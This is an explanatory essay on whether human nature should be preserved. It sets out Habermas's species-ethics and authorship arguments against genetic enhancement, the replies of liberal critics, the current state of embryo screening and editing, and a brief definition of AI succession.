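# Should Human Nature Be Preserved? The Species-Ethics Arguments, Their Liberal Critics, and AI Successors

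## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

In moral and political philosophy, the debate over human nature and enhancement is about whether people may use technology to change the traits humans are born with. It has had roughly its present form since the late 1990s. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the American philosopher Michael Sandel think that altering human nature by genetic or other technical means would damage something that humans share and ought to keep. John Harris, Julian Savulescu and Allen Buchanan, who are among their best-known liberal critics, think that persons matter morally rather than the species as such.

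Real cases also involve danger, expense and social pressure, so the disagreement is easiest to see in a case without them. Suppose doctors can alter an embryo at no risk, and any parents who want the procedure can get it free. A couple use it. Their daughter grows up healthier and quicker-witted than she would otherwise have been, she is glad of what her parents did, and nobody else is worse off. Harris and Savulescu see nothing wrong with this and much to like. Fukuyama worries that equal rights depend on a nature everyone shares, and Sandel worries that parents who choose their children's talents forget how to accept a child as a gift. Habermas would question whether the daughter is unharmed, because someone whose parents designed her may be unable to regard her life as fully her own, and that would be an injury even if she never complained. So the critics do not all believe in wrongs without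 victims, but they all think that the usual liberal way of counting gains and losses to individuals leaves something out.

### Therapy, enhancement and the ways to alter a child

Therapy prevents or treats disease, while enhancement raises a capacity beyond what health requires. The same operation can be either. For example, surgery that strengthens a cyclist's ankle is therapy after an injury and enhancement when the aim is to win races (*Human Enhancement*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015).

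The line between therapy and enhancement is blurry in places. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Bostrom and Roache (2008), two philosophers sympathetic to enhancement, list six difficulties with it. Vaccination, for example, boosts a healthy immune system but looks like ordinary preventive medicine. If a brain disease lowers a brilliant woman's intelligence from two standard deviations above the average to one, curing her counts as therapy, although she was still cleverer than most people while ill. Raising a man with no disease from two standard deviations below the average to one below counts as enhancement, although he ends up less able than most people. Such cases make the line a poor guide to who most needs help. They don't erase it, and Bostrom and Roache note that the difficulties matter only to people who give the line moral or practical weight. Most critics of enhancement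 do, because almost nobody in this literature objects to new medical tools for healing. Bostrom and Roache call those who accept therapy but reject enhancement "bioconservatives", and advocates of enhancement "transhumanists".

Parents could shape a child's genes in two ways. Both start from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory; a typical cycle, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, begins with ten to twenty eggs and leaves a few embryos fit to implant. In embryo selection the clinic tests those embryos and the parents choose one. Nobody changes any DNA. Germline editing does change it, in an embryo, egg or sperm, so that descendants inherit the change. It differs from somatic editing, which alters other cells of a living patient and stops with that patient. Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that US regulators approved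 in 2023, is somatic. (Usage varies: the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) keeps "germline editing" for laboratory research with no plan for reproduction, and regulators mostly say "heritable genome editing" when the aim is a pregnancy.)

Selecting and editing differ ethically because editing changes a child who, on most views of identity, would have existed anyway, whereas selection determines which child exists. A selected child can hardly complain that another choice would have been better for her, because that choice would have produced someone else. If an act is wrong only when it harms an individual, selection is hard to fault, which is one reason its opponents look for a different kind of objection.

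Liberal eugenics is the selection or alteration of children's genes by parents' free choice and not by a state programme. The phrase is deliberately uncomfortable because it recalls the twentieth-century eugenicists, who tried to "improve" the population through socially biased controls on who had children. Defenders of parental choice have to explain what makes the new practice different, apart from the absence of state control. Savulescu goes further than defending choice and argues that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. He calls this principle procreative beneficence. He means it as a moral reason for parents and does not want the state to enforce it.

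### Persons and members of the species

"Human" can mean a member of *Homo sapiens* (the biological sense) or a member of the moral community, with the rights that go with it (the moral sense). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes many apparent disagreements about enhancement to switching between these senses. Philosophers who want to avoid the switch use "person" for a being with the capacities that, on most liberal accounts, ground full moral rights, such as self-awareness and practical reason. An intelligent extraterrestrial would be a person but not human, while a newborn baby is human but, on a strict test of capacities, perhaps not yet a person. Personism is the view that a being has full moral standing because it is a person, not because it is human.

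A being has moral status if its interests or rights count for its own sake. Buchanan splits this idea in two, using "moral standing" for whether a being counts at all and "moral status" for how much it counts. In his terms, chickens and people both have moral standing, but people have higher moral status. Genetic change could in principle produce a new biological species whose members have exactly the same moral status as people now alive. The literature uses "post-persons" only for beings who would have higher moral status than present people.

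Personism rules out the idea that the human species itself, and not only its members, can be wronged or can give us reasons to preserve it. Whether the species has this normative standing is disputed. A more modest position, partiality for humanity, gives extra weight to human beings because they are one's own kind. Someone can hold it without thinking that human beings are worth more from every point of view, just as a mother can save her own child first without thinking that her child is worth more than the neighbour's.

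### Three meanings of "human nature"

Most of the confusion in the debate comes from the phrase "human nature", which can mean three things. It can mean the traits typical of the species, such as walking upright, learning a language and ageing. It can mean an essence that sets a standard of the good, so that a life goes well by fulfilling it. Or it can mean the unchosen natural process by which people get their traits, above all the chance combination of genes at conception.

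An argument about ageing can shift between these meanings. Someone might argue that it is human nature to grow old and die within about a century, that people live well when they live in accordance with human nature, and that a drug to stop ageing would therefore make lives worse. The first premise is true if "human nature" means typical traits, but the second is plausible only if it means the essence that sets the standard, and nothing in the argument connects a typical lifespan with that standard. If typicality were enough, the same reasoning would count against clean water, which also lengthens lives. Bostrom and Roache cite estimates of 20 to 34 years for life expectancy in the Stone Age, which they suggest one might regard as the natural figure for the species, against 81 for people born in Japan in 2006. An opponent of the drug can still give a reason why mortality matters, as Bernard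 Williams did when he argued that an endless life would run out of the projects that give it meaning. But that argument is about what makes a life good, and it would be no stronger or weaker without the word "nature".

Preserving typical human traits can also conflict with preserving the unchosen process that produces them. Correcting the mutation for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal disorder of early childhood, brings a child closer to what is typical of human beings but interferes with that process. Random mutation, left alone, makes the species into something else over enough generations. So "preserving human nature" may forbid a cure or require constant intervention, depending on which sense the speaker has in mind. Roughly, Fukuyama starts from typical traits and tries to derive a standard from them, while Habermas and Sandel care more about how a child gets her traits than about what the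 traits are.

### The main texts

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar gave the liberal position its name in his article "Liberal Eugenics" (1998), where he argued that a state avoids the evils of the older eugenics by staying neutral between parents' ideas of a good life. Habermas published *Die Zukunft der menschlichen Natur* in 2001, and it appeared in English as *The Future of Human Nature* in 2003. The book introduced *Gattungsethik*, or species ethics, his name for human beings' shared understanding of themselves as a species. He thinks morality between persons rests on this understanding. Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* was published in 2002.

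In the United States, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, took up the argument in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a long and mostly wary report on enhancement. The physician and philosopher Leon Kass chaired the council, and Fukuyama and Sandel were members. Sandel set out his own view in a 2004 magazine article, "The Case Against Perfection", which he expanded into a book in 2007. Harris's *Enhancing Evolution*, published the same year, argued that enhancement is often a duty. Buchanan discussed the appeal to human nature and the fear of beings with higher moral status in articles published in 2009, and then in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011).

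These arguments all predate CRISPR, the cheap and fairly precise gene-editing method that laboratories adopted from 2012 onwards. They concerned tests for single-gene diseases and techniques that were still hypothetical.

### Where reproductive technology stands

IVF patients can now pay to have their embryos assessed for complex traits. The US company Nucleus Genomics ranks embryos by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, the company says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence. Its advertisements in the New York subway promise parents their "best baby", a slogan close to the principle of procreative beneficence.

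The predictions are weaker than Nucleus's slogan suggests. Its publicity features a gap of up to 14.3 IQ points. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), an Italian news report, explains from the company's technical document that this is the difference between the highest and lowest predictions in a hypothetical batch of ten embryos. The average embryo would be about halfway between them, so parents who implanted the top one could expect a gain of about seven points over a random pick, if the model is as good as the company claims. The gain would be smaller with the number of embryos that couples usually have. According to Nucleus, the score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in intelligence within families. The National Advertising Division, an American watchdog, has recommended that the company change or withdraw claims about the service.

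The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical practice, even for medical use, and that clinics should not offer it for now. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), its ethics committee says that choosing non-medical traits falls outside reproductive medicine.

As far as anyone has announced, embryo editing remains at the laboratory stage. The only known edited babies resulted from the work of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who revealed the first of them in 2018 and went to prison for three years. Several start-ups now want to make the practice respectable. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics' New York laboratory, where scientists test editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos that carry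 disease mutations. Preventive, in San Francisco, has similar aims. The Slovenian article *Otroci po naročilu* (Bibaleze.si) cites press reports that Preventive has raised $30 million and that its founder plans no implantations for now. Undark also names Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, the second of which closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. US law forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

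Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, told NPR that her only interest is helping people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doesn't believe such claims from the companies and thinks their real business is improving babies. Some enthusiasts are open about this aim. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, which Undark reconstructed from videos and participants' accounts, investors and scientists discussed engineering people to be smarter and stronger, as well as preventing disease.

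Scientific bodies have responded by calling for delay. The 2023 summit's organisers found that the conditions for heritable editing had not been met. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations went further and called for a worldwide ten-year halt in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). ISCT (2025), the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, which co-signed the call, cites too little evidence of safety, the small number of patients who need editing when other therapies are advancing, and the lack of a global ethical consensus. The three organisations repeated their position that November, after news of the commercial efforts, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Their call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium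 on genome editing of the human germline* points out, and national rules are still changing. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable editing in 2025 after objections, and Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a wider consultation began with a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026.

Better experiments could remove the worry about safety, and better medicine could strengthen or weaken the case from need, but neither issue concerns human nature. Only the lack of ethical consensus bears on the philosophers' dispute, and the moratorium reflects that disagreement without favoring either side. Making editing safe would therefore not settle the question about the couple and their daughter that divides Habermas and Harris.

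### AI succession

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the beings who inhabit and direct the future. Unlike even the most drastically enhanced human descendants, these successors would not have human parents. The term covers such different events that a single verdict on all of them is unlikely to be right.

Succession could be gradual or abrupt. People might have fewer children over several generations and hand over one kind of work and one public office after another, until machines ran everything and the last people died of old age. Humanity could also be killed off or forced from power within a few years. The speed of succession doesn't settle whether people consented to it. They might never agree to a gradual succession if they took each step only because it was convenient, while an abrupt one could in theory follow a vote. Even then, it is not obvious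 that a majority can give away the future of those who voted against it.

Another question is whether the successors would be conscious, meaning whether they would experience anything at all. A machine might plan, argue and describe itself fluently, and so seem to have the capacities philosophers use to identify persons, yet feel nothing. If all the successors were like that, the world after humanity could contain science, trade and even music, but no one would be able to enjoy them.

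## Does being genetically designed by one's parents undermine a person's autonomy?

Jürgen Habermas thinks that it can, and his reasons are liberal ones. He spent much of his career asking how people with different ideas of a good life could settle their common rules by giving each other reasons. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he objects to one person permanently settling something about another person's body when nobody can ask her. He grants that his objection would lapse if she could painlessly undo the edit, or if she had asked for it herself as an adult, which would be much like cosmetic surgery. He doesn't claim that DNA is sacred or that natural things are better than artificial ones.

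### The argument from authorship

The argument has five steps:

1. To lead an autonomous life, a person must be able to see herself as its sole author.
2. She can see herself that way only if nobody else decided what she started with.
3. Parents who enhance an embryo decide part of what their child starts with, and they follow their own preferences in doing so.
4. A child can answer her upbringing and later revise what it made of her, but she can do neither with an edit.
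5. Parents who enhance an embryo therefore threaten their child's ability to lead an autonomous life.

The notion of authorship comes from the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. A person doesn't choose her family, her mother tongue or her childhood. As an adult, she can look back on them, regret some parts and keep others, and go on in a way she is prepared to answer for. Kierkegaard thought that she becomes a particular person by doing this. The idea suits Habermas because it doesn't prescribe what kind of life to lead, so both a nun and a stockbroker can live this way.

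Habermas draws on Hannah Arendt to explain why a person needs a starting point that nobody decided if she is to be the author of her own life. Arendt, a German-American political philosopher, used the word "natality" for the fact that each birth brings someone into the world who can begin something new. Habermas takes from her the idea that birth separates what nature has done to a person from what other people will do to her. If upbringing had made a person entirely, she would have nothing of her own from which to judge it, because her standards would also be its product. Habermas thinks her body gives her a starting point of her own, because it came from a process that began before anyone raised her and that nobody controlled. If her parents' wishes also shaped her body, that starting point is partly theirs.

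Bennett (2021) complains that critics have read Habermas as repeating Arendt, when he distinguishes his account of natality from hers. The difference matters because Habermas admits that Arendt's description does not show that an edited person must lose this sense of herself.

Upbringing also puts parents' wishes into a child, often with more effect than an edit would have. Habermas replies that a child can later contest those wishes in a way she cannot contest an edit. A father who makes his son practise the violin has reasons, and although the boy may be too young to follow them, he can ask about them later, decide that they were bad, and overcome the habits and guilt they left behind, if necessary with a therapist's help. An edit involves no such exchange. Parents address nobody when they order it, and by the time the child is old enough to object, objecting does not undo it. Fenton (2006),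 in *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, rejects the argument but sums up its political point well, which is that advocates of parental choice are thinking of the parents' freedom although the child has more freedom to lose.

Habermas's objection doesn't apply to therapy, even though therapy also involves deciding about someone else's genes. A doctor who corrects a mutation for a severe disease can presume that the future patient would agree, because hardly anyone would want the disease. According to Habermas, the doctor then treats the embryo as somebody he may one day have to face. Parents who want a more musical child can't presume her consent in the same way, and they treat the embryo as material for their plans. The exemption covers more than correcting severe diseases, since Habermas counts a stronger immune system and a longer lifespan as compatible with medical aims.

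### A girl edited for music

Musical talent is one of Habermas's examples. Suppose two keen amateur musicians have a clinic edit an embryo so that their daughter will have an exceptional ear and quick fingers, and the edit works. They tell her when she is twelve, and at sixteen she wants to be a vet.

A girl whose parents edited her genes for musical talent can still refuse to play the piano, and Habermas doesn't suppose otherwise. He also sees no loss of freedom if she loves music and takes up her parents' hopes as her own, whether they acted on those hopes through lessons or through a genetic edit. He worries about what he calls dissonant cases, in which the child wants something different from what her parents planned.

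Habermas asks why an edited person shouldn't simply leave her talent unused, which is much the same as asking what this girl has lost that a naturally gifted girl with pushy parents has not. His answer is that the edited girl has someone to hold responsible. A girl with a natural gift for music who wanted to be a vet could only accept her luck. The edited girl can ask her parents why they chose music when a talent for chemistry would have been more useful to her. She may come to think of her body as partly their project, and feel each time she winces at a wrong note that she is doing it on their behalf.

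This answer establishes that her parents are responsible for the edit, but Habermas needs it to show that she is less responsible for what she does with her life, and that doesn't follow. She can also take the matter up with them. They can say that they wanted to give her something they had loved but had no gift for, she can reply that this was selfish, and they can apologise. She might have had the same sort of exchange about ten years of compulsory lessons. Neither exchange would undo what her parents did, whether that was giving her a good ear or taking up ten years of her time.

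Habermas also considers parents who drill a child in music or tennis so early that she has no chance to refuse, and who find later that she wants a different life. He grants that the results may be as specific and irreversible as those of a genetic edit, but he thinks this counts against the drilling. He is right that one questionable practice can't excuse another, so anyone who defends editing by pointing to tennis parents has to be ready to defend those parents too. But granting the similarity weakens his case that editing undermines autonomy. Most people think such parents are overbearing and sometimes cruel, but don't think their grown children are incapable of leading their own lives. If the edited girl is in the same position, her parents may have wronged her in a familiar way and left her autonomy intact.

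### Will designed people feel less free?

Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, separates two arguments that are mixed together in Habermas's book. The first, which Pugh calls the empirical argument, is that enhanced children will feel less free to pursue their own plans. The second, the argument from natality, is that they will lack something anyone needs to think of herself as autonomous at all. Pugh finds most of the liberal replies too hasty. He quotes Buchanan's dismissal of Habermas's case as "profound-sounding rhetoric about freedom" and points out that Buchanan noticed only the empirical argument.

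If the girl believes that she has to play, Pugh thinks reassurance would not easily change her mind, because the thing she wants to rebel against is part of her own body.

Defenders of enhancement reply that it gives a child more freedom. Bostrom, whom Pugh cites, argues that better capacities could open more life plans than they block. On this view the girl has lost nothing by having a good ear, since she can still be a vet and could have been a pianist as well. Pugh answers that autonomy also requires being free to do what one actually wants, and that extra career options do little to make up for it if she feels her parents have ruled out the one she wants.

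Bostrom's point is stronger for capacities that are useful in almost any life. Buchanan and three co-authors call these general-purpose means and give a good memory as an example. Parents who choose one are not obviously planning for a particular career, so the child has less to resent. Habermas accepts that the danger of prescribing an identity is greatest with traits such as hair colour or height, smaller with temperament, smaller again with talents such as music, and smallest with general goods such as strength, intelligence and memory. But he doubts that parents can know whether even these general goods will benefit the child. Someone who can't forget may suffer for it, and a very clever child may attract envy or become restlessly ambitious.

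Pugh replies that parents never know for certain how their choices will affect a child. A bedtime story might make a child deeply sad, but nobody thinks parents should therefore stop reading to her. Parents act on what they can reasonably expect, and they can reasonably expect a good memory to help. Habermas can hardly insist on certainty, because he allows edits for a longer life, which some people would also find a curse.

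The worry that genetic design undermines autonomy would be weaker if later technology let children reverse their edits. Bostrom expects that our descendants will be well able to thwart our plans for them. Pugh is less confident that the option of reversal would protect a child, because she would probably have to wait years before doctors accepted her consent. In the meantime, she might not dare to tell parents who had spent a fortune on her that she wanted the edit reversed, and if she did, they might refuse.

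Evidence about how designed people feel would be better than guesses. Morar (2015), in *An Empirically Informed Critique of Habermas' Argument from Human Nature*, argues that the facts don't support Habermas. He draws on research into children born through assisted reproduction, including a 2004 European study by Barnes and colleagues on family functioning and the children's social and emotional development. He also says there is some evidence that parents who choose a child's sex for non-medical reasons do not seem to cause the psychological effects Habermas assumes.

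These children are not much like the girl in the example. Parents who use IVF only because they are infertile choose no traits, so their children have no design to resent. Sex selection is closer, because the parents did choose a trait, but a boy who wishes they had picked a female embryo is wishing for somebody else to exist in his place. Habermas doesn't expect this boy to complain, since he thinks nobody can imagine having been the other sex and still being the same person. Both he and his critics would therefore predict that sex-selected children are contented, so finding that they are doesn't help to decide between the two views. Morar concedes in a note that nobody yet knows whether changing a particular embryo would have the psychological impact Habermas claims.

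A proper test would need adolescents or adults who know their parents had them edited for a particular trait and who want a life in which that trait is useless. As far as anyone knows, no such people exist, and the oldest children He Jiankui edited are still well short of adolescence. Even with the right subjects, a questionnaire about mood and behaviour might miss what Habermas means, because a cheerful woman with plenty of friends could still think of her life as partly someone else's work.

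### Does autonomy need a natural beginning?

According to the argument from natality, nobody can be the author of their own life without an unchosen genome. Habermas seems to mean this when he calls the chance mixing of genes at conception a necessary presupposition of being able to be oneself. If he is right, even a happy musical prodigy whose parents designed her lacks something, whether or not she misses it, so the argument doesn't depend on surveys of how designed people feel.

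Taken so strictly, the requirement rules out too much. A child whose doctors corrected the Tay-Sachs mutation when she was an embryo doesn't have an unchosen genome either. Her presumed consent may show that the doctors did her no wrong. But as Pugh observes, appealing to it is hard to reconcile with the claim about natality, because the doctors removed the element of chance just as the musical parents did. If the cured child can be autonomous without an unchosen genome, so can the musician. Habermas might answer that a cure imposes no values on a child, but Pugh doubts that health is so neutral. Some deaf parents don't regard deafness as an affliction and wouldn't say that an edit removing it restored a child to health.

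Birth is also an awkward boundary. A woman's diet during pregnancy affects her child's development, and Pugh cites research suggesting that playing music to a foetus can benefit the child. Nobody thinks a person is less the author of her life because her mother ate well and played music to her before she was born, even if the mother hoped to raise a violinist.

The American philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked why it should matter to a person whether her genes come from luck or from a designer, since she controls neither. Habermas answers, in effect, that luck has no intentions. He has a point, since a walker who has to turn back at a fence may reasonably mind more than one who has to turn back at a river, because somebody chose to put the fence there. It is harder to see why the fence would make her less autonomous than the river would.

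Whether the argument works depends on what "sole author" means. A novelist writes in a language that other people made, perhaps on a subject her publisher suggested, but she is still the book's only author because she wrote it and is responsible for it. If being the author of a life is like that, as it seems to be in Kierkegaard, autonomy plausibly requires it. But an edited person can be the author of her life in this sense, since her parents only supplied some of the material. If sole authorship means that nobody else chose any of the material, an edited person can't have it, but neither can anyone whose parents picked her name, her school and the country she grew up in. The premise that autonomy requires sole authorship is plausible in the weaker sense, but the premise about the starting point needs the stronger one.

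Habermas would say that a school is different from a genome, because a person can judge her upbringing only if she has something it hasn't touched. This seems to me the weakest point in his case, because people judge their upbringing with reasons, not genomes, and they learned many of those reasons from the people they are judging. A daughter can condemn her father's snobbery by the standards of fairness he taught her. Pugh suggests something similar on behalf of the liberals, that we may be passive when we are small, but we become autonomous when we can examine our values and desires critically, and that this ability doesn't obviously require that nobody chose our genes.

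### Genes and self-understanding

The most common charge against Habermas is that he exaggerates what genes do. Morar counts about twenty uses of "programmed" in the book and only one passage where Habermas defends himself against the charge of genetic determinism, the view that genes fix what people will be like. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, gathers other versions of the criticism before replying to them. Sruthi Rothenfluch uses genetic research to argue that genes and surroundings interact so variably that something new always enters a child's development. Timothy Murphy similarly calls human contingency "unfinished and unfinishable". Oliver Feeney thinks that arguments like Habermas's rest on a myth about genes and underrate social influences.

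They are right about the biology, but Wienmeister says Habermas's argument concerns how a person understands herself once she knows what her parents did, and doesn't depend on what genes cause. Habermas writes that, however much or little an edit determines, the change "would take place in the mind". Suppose the musical edit had failed and the girl couldn't hold a tune. Her genes would have determined nothing her parents wanted, yet she might feel worse, knowing she had disappointed the parents who designed her.

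Wienmeister relies on a distinction Habermas draws elsewhere between three questions people can ask, which are how to get what they want, who they are and what is worth wanting, and what would be fair when their interests conflict. Critics who cite genetics assume he is asking the first kind of question, which would make his argument depend entirely on what editing causes. Wienmeister reads him as asking the second kind, namely whether human beings want to be creatures whose parents choose their genetic traits. She also rejects Fenton's complaint that Habermas treats human nature as fixed, because he cares about how people come by their traits and has no list of traits to protect.

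Wienmeister acknowledges that Habermas's book is inconsistent. He calls chance at conception a "necessary presupposition" of being oneself in one passage, but says in another that knowing oneself to be designed need not lead to alienation. He even asks why people shouldn't get used to it and say "so what?". Wienmeister takes the more moderate passages to show that he thinks alienation is possible but not inevitable.

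Her reading also creates a difficulty, which she acknowledges. Habermas argued that editing differs from upbringing because nobody can reverse an edit. If this is a claim about how genes shape character, he needs the biological evidence that her reading was supposed to make unnecessary. If only the meaning of the parents' choice for the child matters, then editing and education are both ways of acting on an idea of the good life, and people can argue about either. A community might then decide that some enhancements belong to a good life and that its children would agree, and Habermas would have no decisive objection.

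Hockings (2024), in *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?*, thinks the autonomy argument still has promise if it addresses how children would form a self in a society very different from ours. This may be the most promising form of the argument. If only one girl were edited, her friends, teachers and books would still encourage her to think of her life as her own. If everyone around her took it for granted that parents commission children for particular purposes, she might find it much harder to think that way. But this is another prediction, and it would be even harder to test because it concerns a whole culture.

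### What a possibility of alienation can justify

The mere possibility of alienation justifies very little. Children sometimes resent their names, their religion or their parents' decision to emigrate, but the possibility of resentment doesn't make those choices wrong. Parents also can't avoid the risk by leaving the embryo alone, so a rule against everything that might alienate a child would forbid both editing her and not editing her. Habermas points out that once editing is available, an unedited person can also regard her genes as her parents' decision, because they could have edited them and didn't. The girl's unedited cousin might ask why nobody gave her an ear for music.

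Parents therefore have to weigh how likely alienation is, and how bad it would be, against what the child would lose without the edit. This seems to favour restraint with the musical edit, because a girl without an exceptional ear is not badly off and her parents can still offer her lessons. The edit is also useful mainly in a particular kind of life, which makes it more likely to clash with what she wants. The case for restraint is weaker for a better memory, since she would probably be glad of it whether she became a vet or a pianist. Pugh thinks the dissonant cases are serious enough that even a very small chance of one might count against an edit, but he doubts that the mere possibility makes all germline enhancement wrong.

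Parents who design their daughter could prevent the conflict by never telling her, but Habermas objects that they would then also be deceiving her about an important fact of her own life.

None of this is an argument against the couple whose daughter is glad of what they did. They took a risk, but she has made the result her own, and on Habermas's account she is not alienated. Wienmeister notes that Habermas admits he has no "conclusive moral argument" and asks only for caution and moderation. Habermas still thinks caution is due because he believes that morality itself is at stake, not just the feelings of particular children, since morality depends on how human beings understand themselves as a species.

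## Why does Habermas think equality and morality depend on how the species sees itself?

*The Future of Human Nature* turns from the authorship argument, about how an edited daughter can see herself, to how she and other people can relate to each other. Habermas argues that people are equals only if no one's basic make-up results from another person's irreversible decision. He also makes the deeper claim that the whole morality of equal rights rests on how human beings understand themselves as a species. If that understanding changed, people might lose their reasons for caring about equal rights, even if those rights remained law.

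### Persons of equal birth

Habermas thinks people can be equals while holding unequal power, provided that no one's dependence on another person is irreversible in principle. Every child starts out completely dependent on adults, and most adults depend on someone more powerful, such as an employer or a landlord. But the tenant might have been the landlord, and the child will grow up and may one day look after her father. Habermas also lists the ways in which existing societies fail to treat people as equals, from silent repression to economic exploitation. He thinks these conditions scandalise us because we know they could be different.

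Habermas thinks genetic design creates this kind of dependence. The two amateur musicians designed part of their daughter's body, which she can never do to them. She could edit her own children's genes, but that would only repeat the same relation in the next generation.

All children depend irreversibly on their parents, since parents beget children and never the reverse. Habermas replies that in ordinary procreation this dependence concerns only the child's existence, not what she is like. He calls a teenager's complaint that she never asked to be born "curiously abstract", whereas the edited girl can object to specific traits her parents chose for her.

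Habermas compares morality to an association that someone has to join before she can use any of a member's rights. A daughter whose parents had her genes edited would have the same rights as everyone else, but she might not feel like a full member, knowing that other members had made part of her to order. Habermas isn't predicting that other people will look down on her. He agrees with the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who pointed to test-tube babies who have grown up and argued that people need have no trouble treating edited children as equals either. Habermas also doesn't accuse the parents of violating their daughter's rights, because he doesn't think an embryo has the full rights of a person.

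Vetlesen (2005) notes in a review of the book that many commentators have objected that no child's relationship with her parents is ever fully symmetrical. Fenton adds that unequal relationships are everywhere and that human rights are meant to hold despite them. A daughter can't change places with the parents who chose her mother tongue, or who moved her to another country when she was four. Vetlesen nevertheless sides with Habermas on the difference between upbringing and genetic editing. But although that difference affects how much of her parents' work a daughter can revise, it doesn't make her their inferior.

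Habermas's exemption for therapy also weakens his argument. A woman whose doctors corrected a fatal mutation when she was an embryo can't exchange roles with them or reverse what they did, but Habermas still regards her as their equal because her consent can be presumed. So an irreversible decision about someone's genes doesn't destroy equality by itself. The remaining objection to the musical parents is that they acted without a justification their daughter could be expected to accept. She may be right to complain, but in complaining she treats herself as their equal, since people who accept an inferior position don't usually demand reasons from those above them. Habermas himself expects edited children to call their designers to account. Fenton concludes that anyone independent enough to say no to her makers can address them as moral equals.

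An edit for docility would be different. Habermas mentions docility among the dispositions that parents might choose, and if such an edit worked, it would damage the daughter's ability to say no. The symmetry argument succeeds here, and liberals have every reason to accept it. But it succeeds because this edit damages that ability, so it gives no reason to object to an edit for a good ear.

### Can changing people change what they are owed?

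*Enhancing Equality*, an Oxford paper that draws on Savulescu's work, contains a more basic objection. People are already born unequal in health, looks and intelligence, so equality must be a rule about how to treat them rather than a description of them, and it is puzzling how altering people could alter the rule. Suppose a caterer has to divide a cake equally among ten children. Each child should get a tenth, even if the caterer fed one child beforehand, hypnotised another into disliking cake, and invited his own child, whom he is tempted to favour.

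This reply works well against anyone who thinks that equal rights would lapse once some people had better genes, but less well against Habermas, whose edited daughter resembles the hypnotised child. The child has her slice, but something an adult did to her has stopped her from wanting it, and her parents would be right to be angry with the caterer even though he cut the cake fairly. If editing damaged a person's sense of her own standing as hypnosis damaged this child's appetite, equal treatment afterwards would not repair it. Whether editing would do that is an empirical question, and *Enhancing Equality* fairly complains that critics of enhancement speculate about such effects without robust evidence.

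The paper then compares two gifted musicians, one born with her talent and the other enhanced. The natural musician was lucky and owes her success to no one, much as lottery winners feel no debt to the people who lost. The enhanced musician owes something to whoever enhanced her. If that was the state, she owes the citizens who paid for the enhancement, and may feel more solidarity with them than the natural musician does.

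The comparison is aimed mainly at Sandel, and it casts doubt on the idea that natural luck makes people feel more equal. Habermas sees subordination in the same debt, and how well the comparison answers him depends largely on whom the debt is owed to. A musician who owes something to several million taxpayers isn't subordinate to any of them, but she might be to parents who chose her instrument and now watch her perform. If the state chose the talent as well as paying for it, it would be deciding what sort of people there should be, which most liberals reject. The most attractive arrangement is probably for parents to choose and the public to pay, as it does for some music lessons. But the musician would then owe her fellow citizens only the money, and her parents would still have made the choice, which is what worried Habermas.

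### Moral questions and ethical questions

The claim about the species depends on an unusual distinction between "moral" and "ethical". For Habermas, moral questions are about justice, and people can hope to settle them with rules that are equally in everyone's interest. Ethical questions are about who we are and what kind of life is good for us. It is a moral question whether a man may keep his sister's share of an inheritance, and an ethical one whether she should spend it on training as a vet. Nations face ethical questions too. Habermas's examples are how to deal with the crimes of a former regime and whether to accept nuclear power, which depends partly on how a country's people rank safety against prosperity. Different countries can reasonably answer these questions differently.

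Habermas thinks that philosophers should argue about moral questions and leave ethical ones to the people whose lives they concern. Citizens of a modern society disagree about God and about what makes life worthwhile, and a philosopher has no special authority to tell them how to live. He makes an exception for genetic design. It raises the question of whether we want to be a species in which some members design others, which is an ethical question because it concerns who we are. But no nation or church can answer it for itself alone, since members of every culture think of themselves as human. Nor can anyone who dislikes the answer leave humanity, as they might leave a country. Habermas calls this shared understanding of ourselves as human beings "species ethics".

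This self-understanding has fairly little content. Mary Varney Rorty finds three assumptions in it: that we are each the author of our own life, that we approach others as persons of equal birth who are authors of their own lives, and that we want to be moral, in the sense of living with others in a society that protects everyone's decisions about how to live. Habermas thinks the great religions, despite their differences, converge on a minimal understanding of this kind.

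Habermas thinks that equal rights need people who see themselves as responsible and one another as equals. This is the sense in which he says morality is embedded in a species ethics, and it doesn't imply that human rights can be deduced from that ethics. Promising is a rough comparison. The rule that people should keep their promises is fair to everyone, but only creatures who expect to be the same person next week can follow it. If people stopped thinking of themselves that way, the rule would no longer have any use, even though nobody had refuted it.

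Species ethics also covers human life that has no rights. Habermas describes an amendment to the funeral law of the German state of Bremen that gave stillborn foetuses an anonymous collective burial. Officials had previously classed them as "ethical garbage". People can find that phrase obscene without believing that a foetus has a citizen's rights. Habermas thinks people who recoil from research that destroys embryos are reacting in much the same way, with something closer to disgust than to anger at an injustice.

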